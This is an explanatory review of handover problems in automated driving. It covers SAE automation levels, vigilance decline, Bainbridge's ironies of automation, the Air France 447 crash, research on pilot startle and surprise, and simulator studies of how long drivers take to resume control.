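# When automated vehicles fail: handover, inattention and human error in emergencies

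## Who drives, who watches, and how these systems fail

An automated vehicle is a car, lorry or bus in which computers, using cameras, radar and other sensors, do some or all of the driving. In most of those that private buyers can own, the system drives for only part of a trip. A person drives to the motorway, switches the system on, and drives again when the motorway ends or the system encounters something it cannot handle. This change from machine to person, called the handover or takeover, is a weak point because the person may have had little to do for some time, may be looking elsewhere, and may have only seconds to act. Psychologists observed the same problem among radar observers, pilots and industrial plant operators long before automated vehicles were on the road.

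### Levels 2, 3 and 4

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Handover problems arise mainly at Levels 2 and 3, while Level 4 is meant to work without handover. These three levels differ in who must notice when something goes wrong and who must act on it.

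| Level | What the system does | Who must notice a failure | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (driver assistance) | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The driver, who watches the road throughout | The driver, at once |
| Level 3 (conditional automation) | Drives the car under set conditions | The system, except for faults that a person in the car would plainly feel | The person in the driver's seat, when asked |
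| Level 4 (driverless within limits) | Drives the car within set limits | The system | The system, which must reach safety without a driver |

SAE International calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", but the person at the wheel is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. According to the plain-language chart reproduced in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged".

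At Level 3 the person may look away from the road. The system monitors itself for faults and checks whether it is nearing its operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. When it detects trouble it issues a takeover request, a signal that the person must drive, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Experiments are needed to test whether that is long enough. Until the request comes, the person only has to be receptive. SAE International distinguishes this from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. The person must also be receptive to obvious mechanical trouble. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the person should feel it and take the wheel, even without a request.

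A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop (a minimal risk manoeuvre) if nobody takes over, so its passenger may sleep. Some Level 3 cars can sometimes do this, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder beside them. A car that could do it in every case within its operating limits would be Level 4.

The levels describe the role that the maker assigns to the driver, and drivers do not always perform it. Under the standard, someone who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, not to the whole car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next, with the driver's duties changing in between. Marketing labels such as "Level 2-Plus" have blurred the distinctions further. The chair of the SAE committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that no such level exists.

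In everyday speech, people are even less precise and use "driverless" for all three levels, which is why SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) avoided the phrase "driverless vehicle". The 2021 edition also treats "self-driving" as ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody is in the driver's seat, that somebody is there but not driving, or only that the car is doing part of the work. In the engineers' stricter sense, a car is operating without a driver only when nobody on board has to drive or be ready to drive.

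### Four kinds of failure

Failures differ in how much warning they give, and the warning largely settles what a person can still do about them.

The mildest kind of failure is a limit known in advance. A motorway exit is on the map, so a Level 3 car can issue its takeover request in good time. The person in the driver's seat puts down the phone, looks around and takes over the driving. A Level 2 car may give no prompt, but its driver can read the road signs.

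Automated systems can reach their limits suddenly at roadworks, crash scenes and stretches of worn lane markings. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. It can cover a short gap by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, for example, but when the lines disappear for longer it asks the driver to take over. The driver then has to resume steering, work out what is wrong with the road and choose a way through. The time budget for this, from the request to the moment when it would be too late to act, depends on how early the system detected the problem. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, and so should already have seen the problem.

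In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, usually because it has not detected that anything is wrong. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025). The car's sensors work, but its developers did not expect the situation and so did not design for it. Engineers treat such risks under one safety standard, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and broken parts under another.

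When a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver alone must see the pedestrian, realise that the car is not going to brake, and brake. This is hard to realise in time because a car that will brake late looks for a while just like a car that will not brake. A silent failure is worse at Level 3, because the person may legitimately be reading and the system, having detected no problem, does not alert them to take over. The standard's vocabulary hides some of this. SAE International does not count a momentary lapse at Level 2 as a "system failure" if it results from the system's inherent design limits. By this definition, a Level 2 car that steers towards an obstacle it was never able to recognise has not failed, because the driver is expected to intervene in such cases.

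The last kind is a sudden technical fault, such as the loss of a sensor or a computer. The system usually detects the problem, but the warning comes at the same moment as the fault. A driver assistance system that loses a camera may show a message and switch off at once, so the driver must steer immediately. A Level 3 system that loses a radar issues a takeover request, slows down and continues for several seconds. At Level 4, a backup computer takes over and stops the car, and passengers don't have to do anything. If the whole power supply fails, the backup computer may be unable to stop the car, and the standard provides for a separate vehicle function that brakes it to a halt in its path.

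Human help therefore matters least at the motorway exit, which comes with ample notice. It matters most when the system fails without warning, and then only a person who was already watching can give it.

### The decline of vigilance

Scientists began studying how well people watch for rare events during the Second World War. British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay with radar, looking for the small blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that the observers had extensive training and good reason to try hard, yet missed more and more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy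 fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement. By one estimate in the National Academies chapter, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when signals are rare. They also do worse when signals come at irregular intervals. A driving system that fails once in many thousands of kilometres, at unpredictable moments, combines both conditions and is therefore very hard to supervise.

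Psychologists still dispute why vigilance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, considers three explanations: observers get worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or stop paying attention for stretches. There is less dispute about what helps. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which counts against any safety case that relies on an instruction in the owner's manual to pay attention.

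Applying this to driving calls for some caution, because the Clock Test is far duller than traffic. In experiments with complicated displays, where any of 6 to 36 sources might give a signal, observers showed little or no decline over several hours. But they still missed many signals, so a more complex scene may slow the decline without making people reliable observers.

### Bainbridge's argument

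Mackworth's result is one premise in the much larger argument of *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with examples from flight decks, and did not discuss cars. The irony of her title is that automating a process can enlarge the problems with its human operator.

1. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.
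2. What remains is mostly to watch the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, and skill fades without use. A former expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a novice. This happens just when the plant is misbehaving and the work demands more skill than usual.
4. Taking over also requires a mental picture of what the plant is doing, and that takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act quickly can do so only on minimal information.
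5. Nobody can watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm must do the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working.
6. The computer is there because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and has been left with what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

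It follows that the most successful systems, those that hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to cars more strongly than others. The loss of skill is probably a smaller worry for someone who still drives by hand every day than for a plant operator who no longer touches the controls. The missing mental picture seems a bigger worry, because a driver has only seconds to form one, while Bainbridge's operators took many minutes. Car buyers also get nothing like an operator's training, which Bainbridge thought was the remedy successful automation would need most.

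Bainbridge also argues that a system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. She notes that an aircraft in flight cannot simply be shut down. A car can stop, although stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous.

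### Out of the loop, overreliance and mode confusion

Later research on drivers uses three terms that are easy to confuse. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow the situation well enough to control it. For example, a driver may be answering e-mail in a traffic jam while a Level 3 system drives, as the rules allow. When a takeover request sounds, she looks up but does not know that a motorcycle is passing on her left. She is out of the loop because she has lost track of the traffic, even though she trusts the system no more than she should and knows exactly what it is doing.

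Overreliance means trusting a system to do more than it can and watching it too little. For example, a driver using Level 2 assistance looks down at his phone as two busy lanes merge, because the car has always handled this before. He may know that the system is on and that it is only assistance, but he overestimates what it can do.

Mode confusion is acting as if the system were in a different state from the one it is in. For example, a driver who ends a stretch of Level 3 driving may assume that the car has dropped back to Level 2 and is still steering, when it has returned all control to her, so the car drifts. Mode confusion is one cause of automation surprise, in which a system does something that its user did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

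Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Van der Ploeg and colleagues define mode confusion as any mismatch between the user's idea of a system and reality, which includes much of what others call overreliance. Narrower definitions are more useful for design, because a clearer display of the active mode might have helped the driver whose car drifted but would have done little for the driver with the motorcycle beside her.

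Even that help has limits. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), sixteen people drove a modified Volvo on a public road near Gothenburg. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden human does the driving that participants take to be automatic. Here that person sat in the back seat. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3. Some drivers switched Level 2 off without meaning to, and some were confused about the mode after leaving Level 3. Each participant used two displays, one of which the researchers had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports errors with both and puts much of the blame on what people believed about automated cars before they got in.

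A sample of sixteen drivers is too small to show how common such errors are, and the errors may have been beginners' mistakes, since the drivers had first used the system that day. But other evidence also suggests that mixing levels of automation contributes to mode errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) in which drivers who alternated between partial and conditional automation made more mode errors than drivers who used only partial automation.

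### Keeping the driver engaged, or doing without one

This leaves open whether a person can be a dependable backup for a machine that rarely fails. Crashes and experiments with real drivers can test that, but researchers disagreed about it well before Level 3 cars were on sale. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) reports the views of twelve specialists interviewed in 2015.

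One broad answer is to keep the person engaged. Bart van Arem, a transport researcher at Delft, wanted research to ensure that drivers stay alert and aware of the situation even when they are not steering, and he accepted that this would leave them able to do little else. Thierry Bellet, of the French transport research institute, thought that Bainbridge's ironies remained "exactly the same" and that it was time to propose solutions. His included systems that assist drivers without replacing them, and ways of keeping people in the loop while the automation is on. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), similarly advises designers to avoid automating so much that the user becomes bored.

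The other answer is to design vehicles that need no driver. Neville Stanton, of the University of Southampton, argued that automated vehicles make sense only if drivers don't have to drive, supervise or accept liability. In 2015 he thought that was still rather far off. Like the others, he wanted to support the driver, but only until then. He preferred what he called background automation, such as emergency braking, which leaves the driver driving and intervenes when the driver makes a mistake. Bellet would also have allowed full automation without a responsible driver in places set aside for it, such as a dedicated motorway lane. Companies that run driverless taxis have since chosen to remove the driver in ordinary city traffic.

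Keeping the driver engaged requires a better way to hold attention than telling people to pay attention, and it takes away much of the free time that makes automation attractive. A car without a driver must be able to reach safety after its own faults and cope with a pedestrian in unusual light, because nobody on board is responsible for watching the road.

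## Air France 447: a sudden handover to trained pilots

Airline pilots are about the best human backup an automated system could have, because they train for years, practise failures in simulators and work in pairs. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot switched itself off without advance warning. The two pilots at the controls stalled the aeroplane, although it could still fly. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

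The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012. Search teams had needed almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and recover the flight recorders. The recorders show what the pilots said and did, but the BEA had to infer what they believed. A working group that included pilots, a cognitive scientist and a doctor helped it do this.

### From disconnection to impact

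Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32 and with 2,936 hours of flight experience, was at the controls. The copilot on the left, aged 37 and with 6,547 hours, was monitoring. They were cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud. The flying pilot expected turbulence and wanted to climb, but the air was too warm.

**2:10:05.** Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes from which an aeroplane's computers calculate its airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust, and the flying pilot said "I have the controls". The flight computers also changed from "normal" to "alternate" control law, the rules by which they turn movements of the stick into movements of the aeroplane. In normal law they prevent a stall, even if a pilot holds the stick fully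 back. In alternate law they only warn of one. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, the angle of attack, and loses lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.)

The flying pilot saw the aeroplane roll 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. His display probably also showed a loss of about 300 feet, most of it an error caused by the blocked pitot tubes. He moved the stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up. The BEA thinks he may have been trying to regain his cruising height. The stall warning sounded briefly, and the monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" The monitoring pilot may have considered the warning irrelevant, since he may not have noticed the nose-up inputs or the change of control law.

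At 2:10:16, the monitoring pilot said, "We've lost the speeds," and began reading out the messages on the central display. They listed the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. None indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. A crew could conclude that the danger was flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural way to prevent that. By then the nose was rising to 11 degrees.

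The monitoring pilot saw from the instruments that they were climbing, and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand airspeed reading became correct again, at 223 knots. The monitoring pilot then switched his colleague's right-hand display to another data source, apparently to help, which prolonged the false reading there. The recorders did not store the right-hand speed, so nobody knows exactly what the flying pilot saw.

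At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall" and a noise like a cricket. The flying pilot set full thrust and kept pulling back. Four seconds earlier the flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, had reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the new mode, the warning or the shaking of the airframe that followed. Another alert had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds, and the BEA could not rule out that the pilots never identified the stall warning. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all three airspeed displays were correct again and agreed at 185 knots, but the aeroplane was near 38,000 feet and about to fall.

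At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and the flying pilot took it back almost at once without a word. The captain returned five seconds later. The aeroplane was soon dropping at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, which the cockpit displays did not show. The stall warning then stopped because, to prevent false alarms, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and silence the warning when the measured speed is below 60 knots. "I have no more displays," said the flying pilot at 2:12:02. About fifteen seconds later he correctly lowered the nose. The measured speed became valid again and the stall warning resumed. Anyone who trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

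**2:14:28.** The recordings end, with the nose 16 degrees up.

The BEA finds it fairly easy to understand why the pilot first pulled back on the stick, but much harder to understand why he kept pulling. It offers several possible reasons, including a fixation on the roll, the earlier wish to climb and mental overload, and does not choose between them. Some of the crew's other errors were common. When earlier crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise, none applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. It is therefore hard to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots.

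### Automation surprise

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied how people work with automated cockpits, gave the standard account of such episodes in *Automation Surprises* (1997). The system may surprise its user by doing something unexpected or by failing to do something expected, but the trouble starts earlier. The system may change mode by itself, or act on data that the user cannot see, while its displays give little sign of either. The user's idea of what the system is doing then drifts from what it is really doing, and nothing corrects it until the aeroplane behaves oddly. The user is left asking what the system is doing now, why, what it will do next and how it got into this mode.

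The Air France crew faced most of these questions at once. The disconnection was obvious, as Bainbridge thought failures should be, but its cause was not. When the computers detected that the speed measurements disagreed, they reacted and displayed the consequences one after another, leaving the pilots to work back to the cause. The BEA believes the crew took the messages for an accumulation of separate faults. The flight director's return in a climbing mode is closer to the classic pattern, because a mode changed and nobody remarked on it.

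### Startle, surprise and the effect of stress

The BEA gave startle a major role in the accident, but later researchers have asked whether startle is the right word. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) treats startle and surprise as two reactions with different causes. Startle is a brief bodily reflex to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a pistol shot. The muscles tense, the eyes blink, the heart beats faster, and the first measurable signs come within 10 to 20 milliseconds. Surprise is a slower reaction to a mismatch between what a person observes and what they expected. Lightning that strikes an aeroplane in a thunderstorm will startle a pilot even if they expected it, while an instrument reading that makes no sense may surprise the pilot without startling them.

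Pilots seem to report surprise much more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* cites a count of 902 cases of surprise and 134 of startle in incident reports filed in the United States between 1994 and 2013. The count covers only events that someone chose to report, so it does not give true rates.

Landman and colleagues base their model on the frame, a mental structure that links separate observations and gives them meaning. In cruise, a pilot's frame is that the aeroplane is level, the autopilot is flying and the speed is steady. The pilot uses it to decide where to look, what a reading means and what to do next. When an observation contradicts the frame strongly enough, the pilot is surprised and has to explain the contradiction. The pilot may dismiss the observation as a mistake and keep the frame, add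 detail to the frame so that the observation fits, or replace the frame. Replacing it, called reframing, takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it. Someone who has lost one frame and not found another can still see and act, but reacts to one signal after another without a plan.

Stress makes reframing harder because it impairs the abilities needed to find a new explanation. Landman (2019) writes in her doctoral thesis that stress reduces working memory and the ability to switch between tasks. It also makes people less able to direct their attention according to their goals, so they attend to whatever is loud, bright or threatening. Stressed people find it harder to ignore irrelevant information and to see how pieces of information relate to each other, and they prefer familiar, simple responses. This fits the cockpit of Flight 447, where one pilot was absorbed by the roll and the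 other by the messages, and neither worked out the single explanation that connected the wrong speed, the climb and the stall.

To prevent similar accidents, pilots need to learn to calm down if startle led to the errors, or to practise making sense of strange situations if surprise did. Landman began her research under a title about startle and shifted her focus towards surprise as she went on. The recordings cannot show which reaction was responsible on Flight 447, because the event that startled the crew also contradicted their expectations.

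### Surprised pilots in a simulator

Experiments can separate the two better than an accident can. For *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, in a moving simulator. After practising stall recovery, each pilot faced the same stall, caused by a sudden tailwind, in two runs whose order varied. In one run, the pilots knew the stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed they had moved on to a part of the study about illusions of balance, and the stall came a few seconds before they were due to start a climb.

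The researchers checked whether each pilot followed four parts of the standard recovery.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and far enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

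No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised, and fourteen met fewer. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Part of that delay arose because the experimenters had just asked the surprised pilots to read a scale low in the cockpit, away from the flight displays. That distraction less easily explains the change in what the pilots did first. All twenty recovered safely in both runs, and they did not report significantly more anxiety when surprised. The experiment therefore shows that surprise disrupts a procedure practised within the same session, even in people who are not especially afraid, but it did not test the combined effect of surprise and real fear.

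A newer study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), found contrary evidence. In it, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall alarm. As they flew, they heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Their reactions slowed by 49 milliseconds for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, but surprise had no significant effect of its own. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less.

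The two results are compatible because the number-sorting task measured how much mental capacity pilots had to spare, while the stall experiment tested whether they chose the right action. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were not puzzling enough to require much reframing. A pilot who sees a black screen knows at once that the display has failed, even if the failure is unexpected. The pilots of Flight 447 did not know at once what had happened, and in such accidents the difficulty of finding an explanation probably matters more than the initial shock.

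### How far the comparison with cars holds

A driver whose car hands back control has no simulator training, no colleague and only seconds to respond. The professional pilots of Air France 447 failed with four minutes, but the accident supports only a limited conclusion about drivers. It does not show that they have no chance, because some of the pilots' advantages helped them less than one would expect and some of their difficulties do not arise on a road.

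Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. Air France's exercise covered the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, without the stream of fault messages that they met over the Atlantic. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why they did not connect the event with the procedure. Varied practice seems to help. In an experiment in Landman's thesis, ten pilots who had trained with unannounced and changing problems coped better with a new one than ten who had trained with predictable exercises. Landman also tested a short checklist for startled or surprised pilots, which began with a moment of deliberate relaxation. It improved their later decisions but seemed to interfere with their first reactions, and a driver may have time only for a first reaction.

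Having two pilots also had both advantages and drawbacks. The monitoring pilot did notice the climb, and a lone pilot might not have. But on this aeroplane one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the stick, and towards the end both were moving their sticks at once. A driver has no colleague who could point out a mistake or interfere with the controls.

The extra time did not save the crew either, because they did not find an explanation in it. For drivers, a longer time budget is most useful when they can see what the trouble is, which is usually easier on a road. The pilots were in cloud at night and knew their situation only from instruments, some of which were wrong. A driver who looks up can often see the stopped lorry or the roadworks.

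The greatest difference between the aeroplane and a car is the emergency action. Losing speed endangered the aeroplane, and its pilots had to understand the problem before they could choose the right response, which was to push the nose down even though the aeroplane was already falling. In a car, braking is familiar and often right, and it gains time even for a driver who has not understood what went wrong. But braking alone will not keep a car in its lane when the steering assistance drops out in a bend, and a driver who believes that the car is about to brake for her will not brake in time. The lesson of Flight 447 therefore applies best to failures in which a driver has to work out what the system is doing, and least to a visible obstacle on a straight road.

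### Surprise in ordinary automated driving

*Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pilots can draw on technical knowledge of their systems to make sense of a surprise, while users of automated cars rely more on habit and on what they see and feel. The researchers wanted to know whether surprise occurs when nothing goes wrong. In their Wizard-of-Oz study, twenty people aged 23 to 54 watched funny animal videos in the back of a converted Renault Espace on motorways near Eindhoven. A partition hid the human driver, a screen showed the road ahead, and a dummy steering wheel turned in front of the passenger. Each person rode the 17-kilometre route twice, once with a wristband that vibrated before certain manoeuvres, and gave an interview afterwards.

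Some participants were surprised during the rides. One felt harsh braking and could see no car ahead to explain it. Another expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle, but it stayed behind. A third noticed that the car was somewhere new, realised how little attention they had been paying, and felt overwhelmed. Participants also differed greatly in how much they watched. Longer looks away from the video took up between 0.4 and 66 per cent of a ride, and each person's habits stayed much the same on both rides. Designers who assume a typical level of attention will therefore be wrong about many passengers.

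Dong and colleagues call their study exploratory, and its method is better suited to finding kinds of surprise than to counting them. They identified surprising moments from the interviews themselves, without asking participants to pick them out. Participants had been told to imagine that the car was automated, and some of the abrupt manoeuvres were scripted. Nobody had to take over, and the participants' pedals and wheel did nothing. The study can show that a car may confuse its occupants while driving correctly, and how. Experiments in which people have to drive are needed to find out how often this happens and whether confused people take over more slowly or less well.

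## Takeover experiments: how long drivers need after a warning

Nearly all participants in takeover experiments have been tested in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, who took 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Some drivers take several times as long. These times cover only the period up to a driver's first action, and a driver who has touched the brake may not yet know what is on the road ahead.

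### The standard experiment

A participant sits in a simulator, often a real car body in front of a projected motorway, and practises switching the automation on and off. The simulated car then drives itself while the participant reads, types on a phone, watches a video or does memory exercises. In one common scenario, two crashed vehicles block the lane ahead. A tone sounds, a message appears on the dashboard, and the participant has perhaps seven seconds to brake or change lanes. In other scenarios, the lane markings disappear or the automated stretch of road ends, with no obstacle in the way.

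Takeover experiments mainly measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request until the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the system. In experiments without a request, it starts when the hazard appears. Researchers need a threshold to distinguish a deliberate action from an accidental brush of the wheel. In an early and widely imitated experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) counted an action as deliberate once the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Other laboratories chose different thresholds, so their takeover times are not exactly comparable.

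Many researchers also assess takeover quality, which is how well the person drives after taking over. Hard braking, sharp swerving, drifting out of the lane and coming close to a collision all lower it, but there is no agreed scale. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of takeover quality. Some of them conflict. For example, braking abruptly may improve a driver's result on one indicator by keeping the car further from a wreck ahead, but worsen it on another by frightening everyone in the car.

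### From the first glance to full control

A driver who is typing on her phone when the tone sounds has to notice the request to take over and look up. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) report in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* that drivers first look at the road within about 2 seconds on average in simulators and within about 3 on a test track. The driver also has to put the phone down, reach for the wheel and find the pedals. In another experiment, Zhang's group found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the arms had far to move.

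She then has to understand the situation. She may see the wreck at once, but to choose between braking and steering, she also needs to know whether a car is coming up in the next lane and how fast. Then she has to brake or steer smoothly in a car whose speed and steering she has not felt for some time. *Highly automated driving* (2025), a study of the abilities that predict a successful takeover, found that hand–eye coordination helped predict success but more complex attention skills did not. Regaining control can take much longer than the first response. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers whose automation switched off without a prior request took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, and up to about 40 seconds to drive steadily again.

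These stages overlap, and the driver usually starts to move before she understands the problem. She must take the wheel whatever is wrong with the road, and she knows this from the warning tone alone. To understand the problem, she has to look in several directions and watch how other vehicles move, and trying harder does not speed this up much. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios, as expected of a near-reflex. Similarly, the pilot flying Air France 447 said "I have the controls" almost immediately, although the crew never worked out what had happened.

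### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, one for each condition in each study, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The differences come from the task at least as much as from the drivers. In one of the fastest experiments, all people had to do was brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

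To separate the influences, the researchers compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies and fitted a statistical model that combined both. The model starts from a typical experiment in which a Level 3 car sounds a warning with eight seconds or less to spare, the driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free, and no other road users are in the way. The table shows how changing one feature of that experiment affects the estimated average.

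| Change to the typical experiment | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Task on a handheld device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency, such as 8 to 15 seconds to spare | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency, such as 15 seconds or more to spare | 3.43 s |

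Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. However, part of the effect comes from how takeover times are measured and averaged. A driver cannot record a takeover time of six seconds if the car reaches the wreck after five, and the studies left drivers who never reacted out of their averages. The averages for short time budgets therefore overstate how well drivers performed.

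Holding a device comes next. When researchers compared the two conditions within one experiment, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task with free hands added 0.29. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no clear effect on takeover time. A newer simulator experiment, *When Context Dominates* (2026), is consistent with this. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues gave drivers a conversation, a memory task or nothing to do, then confronted them with a pedestrian or a crash scene. The kind of hazard mattered more than the task, and manoeuvres around pedestrians were longer and more variable.

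Practice also helps. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the averages come from people who had taken over a few minutes earlier. A car owner who rarely has to take over will be more like a participant on the first trial.

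More surprisingly, age had no consistent effect, even though six of the studies compared groups with ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest older drivers may compensate by getting less absorbed in other tasks and by taking over promptly even when they don't have to. The lack of a consistent age effect may not extend to drivers over 80, whom few studies have included.

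Average takeover times were strongly correlated with the spread of individual times (0.82). A condition that slows the average driver usually also widens the gap between average and slow drivers. If holding a phone adds a second to the average, it probably adds more than a second for drivers who were already slow.

Researchers in Athens later pooled 51 studies and reached partly different results. They too found that drivers took longer when they had more time, by 1.8 per cent for each extra second. But they found that each step up in traffic shortened takeover times by about 11 per cent, whereas Zhang and colleagues found drivers about half a second slower when there was traffic. The Athens analysis also found that urgent requests lengthened takeover times by 37 per cent, while Zhang's found that urgent situations shortened them. The results may differ partly because an urgent-sounding request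 is not the same as an urgent situation. Traffic could both speed drivers up, by keeping them alert before the request, and slow them down, by giving them more to check after it. Until someone separates these effects, a designer should not count on traffic to make drivers quicker.

### How long the time budget should be

Gold and colleagues warned drivers travelling at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers responded after 2.1 seconds on average with the five-second warning and after 2.9 seconds with the seven-second warning. With the shorter warning, they also braked more often and had less time to check their blind spot. The Athens researchers found the same pattern across studies, in which shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more weaving and somewhat more crashes. A fast response may therefore be a sign of a dangerous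 situation, and a car maker that aimed only for short takeover times could make its cars less safe.

Liang and colleagues split the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first action to understand the problem and deal with it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2021) that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from ten studies that recommended a time budget. By that estimate, more than two-thirds of a sufficient budget comes after the driver's first action, when most experiments stop timing.

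Even six seconds may be too little. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers tested, so they could not tell whether more time would have helped. The recommendations range from 7 to 15 seconds because the studies used different speeds, hazards and criteria.

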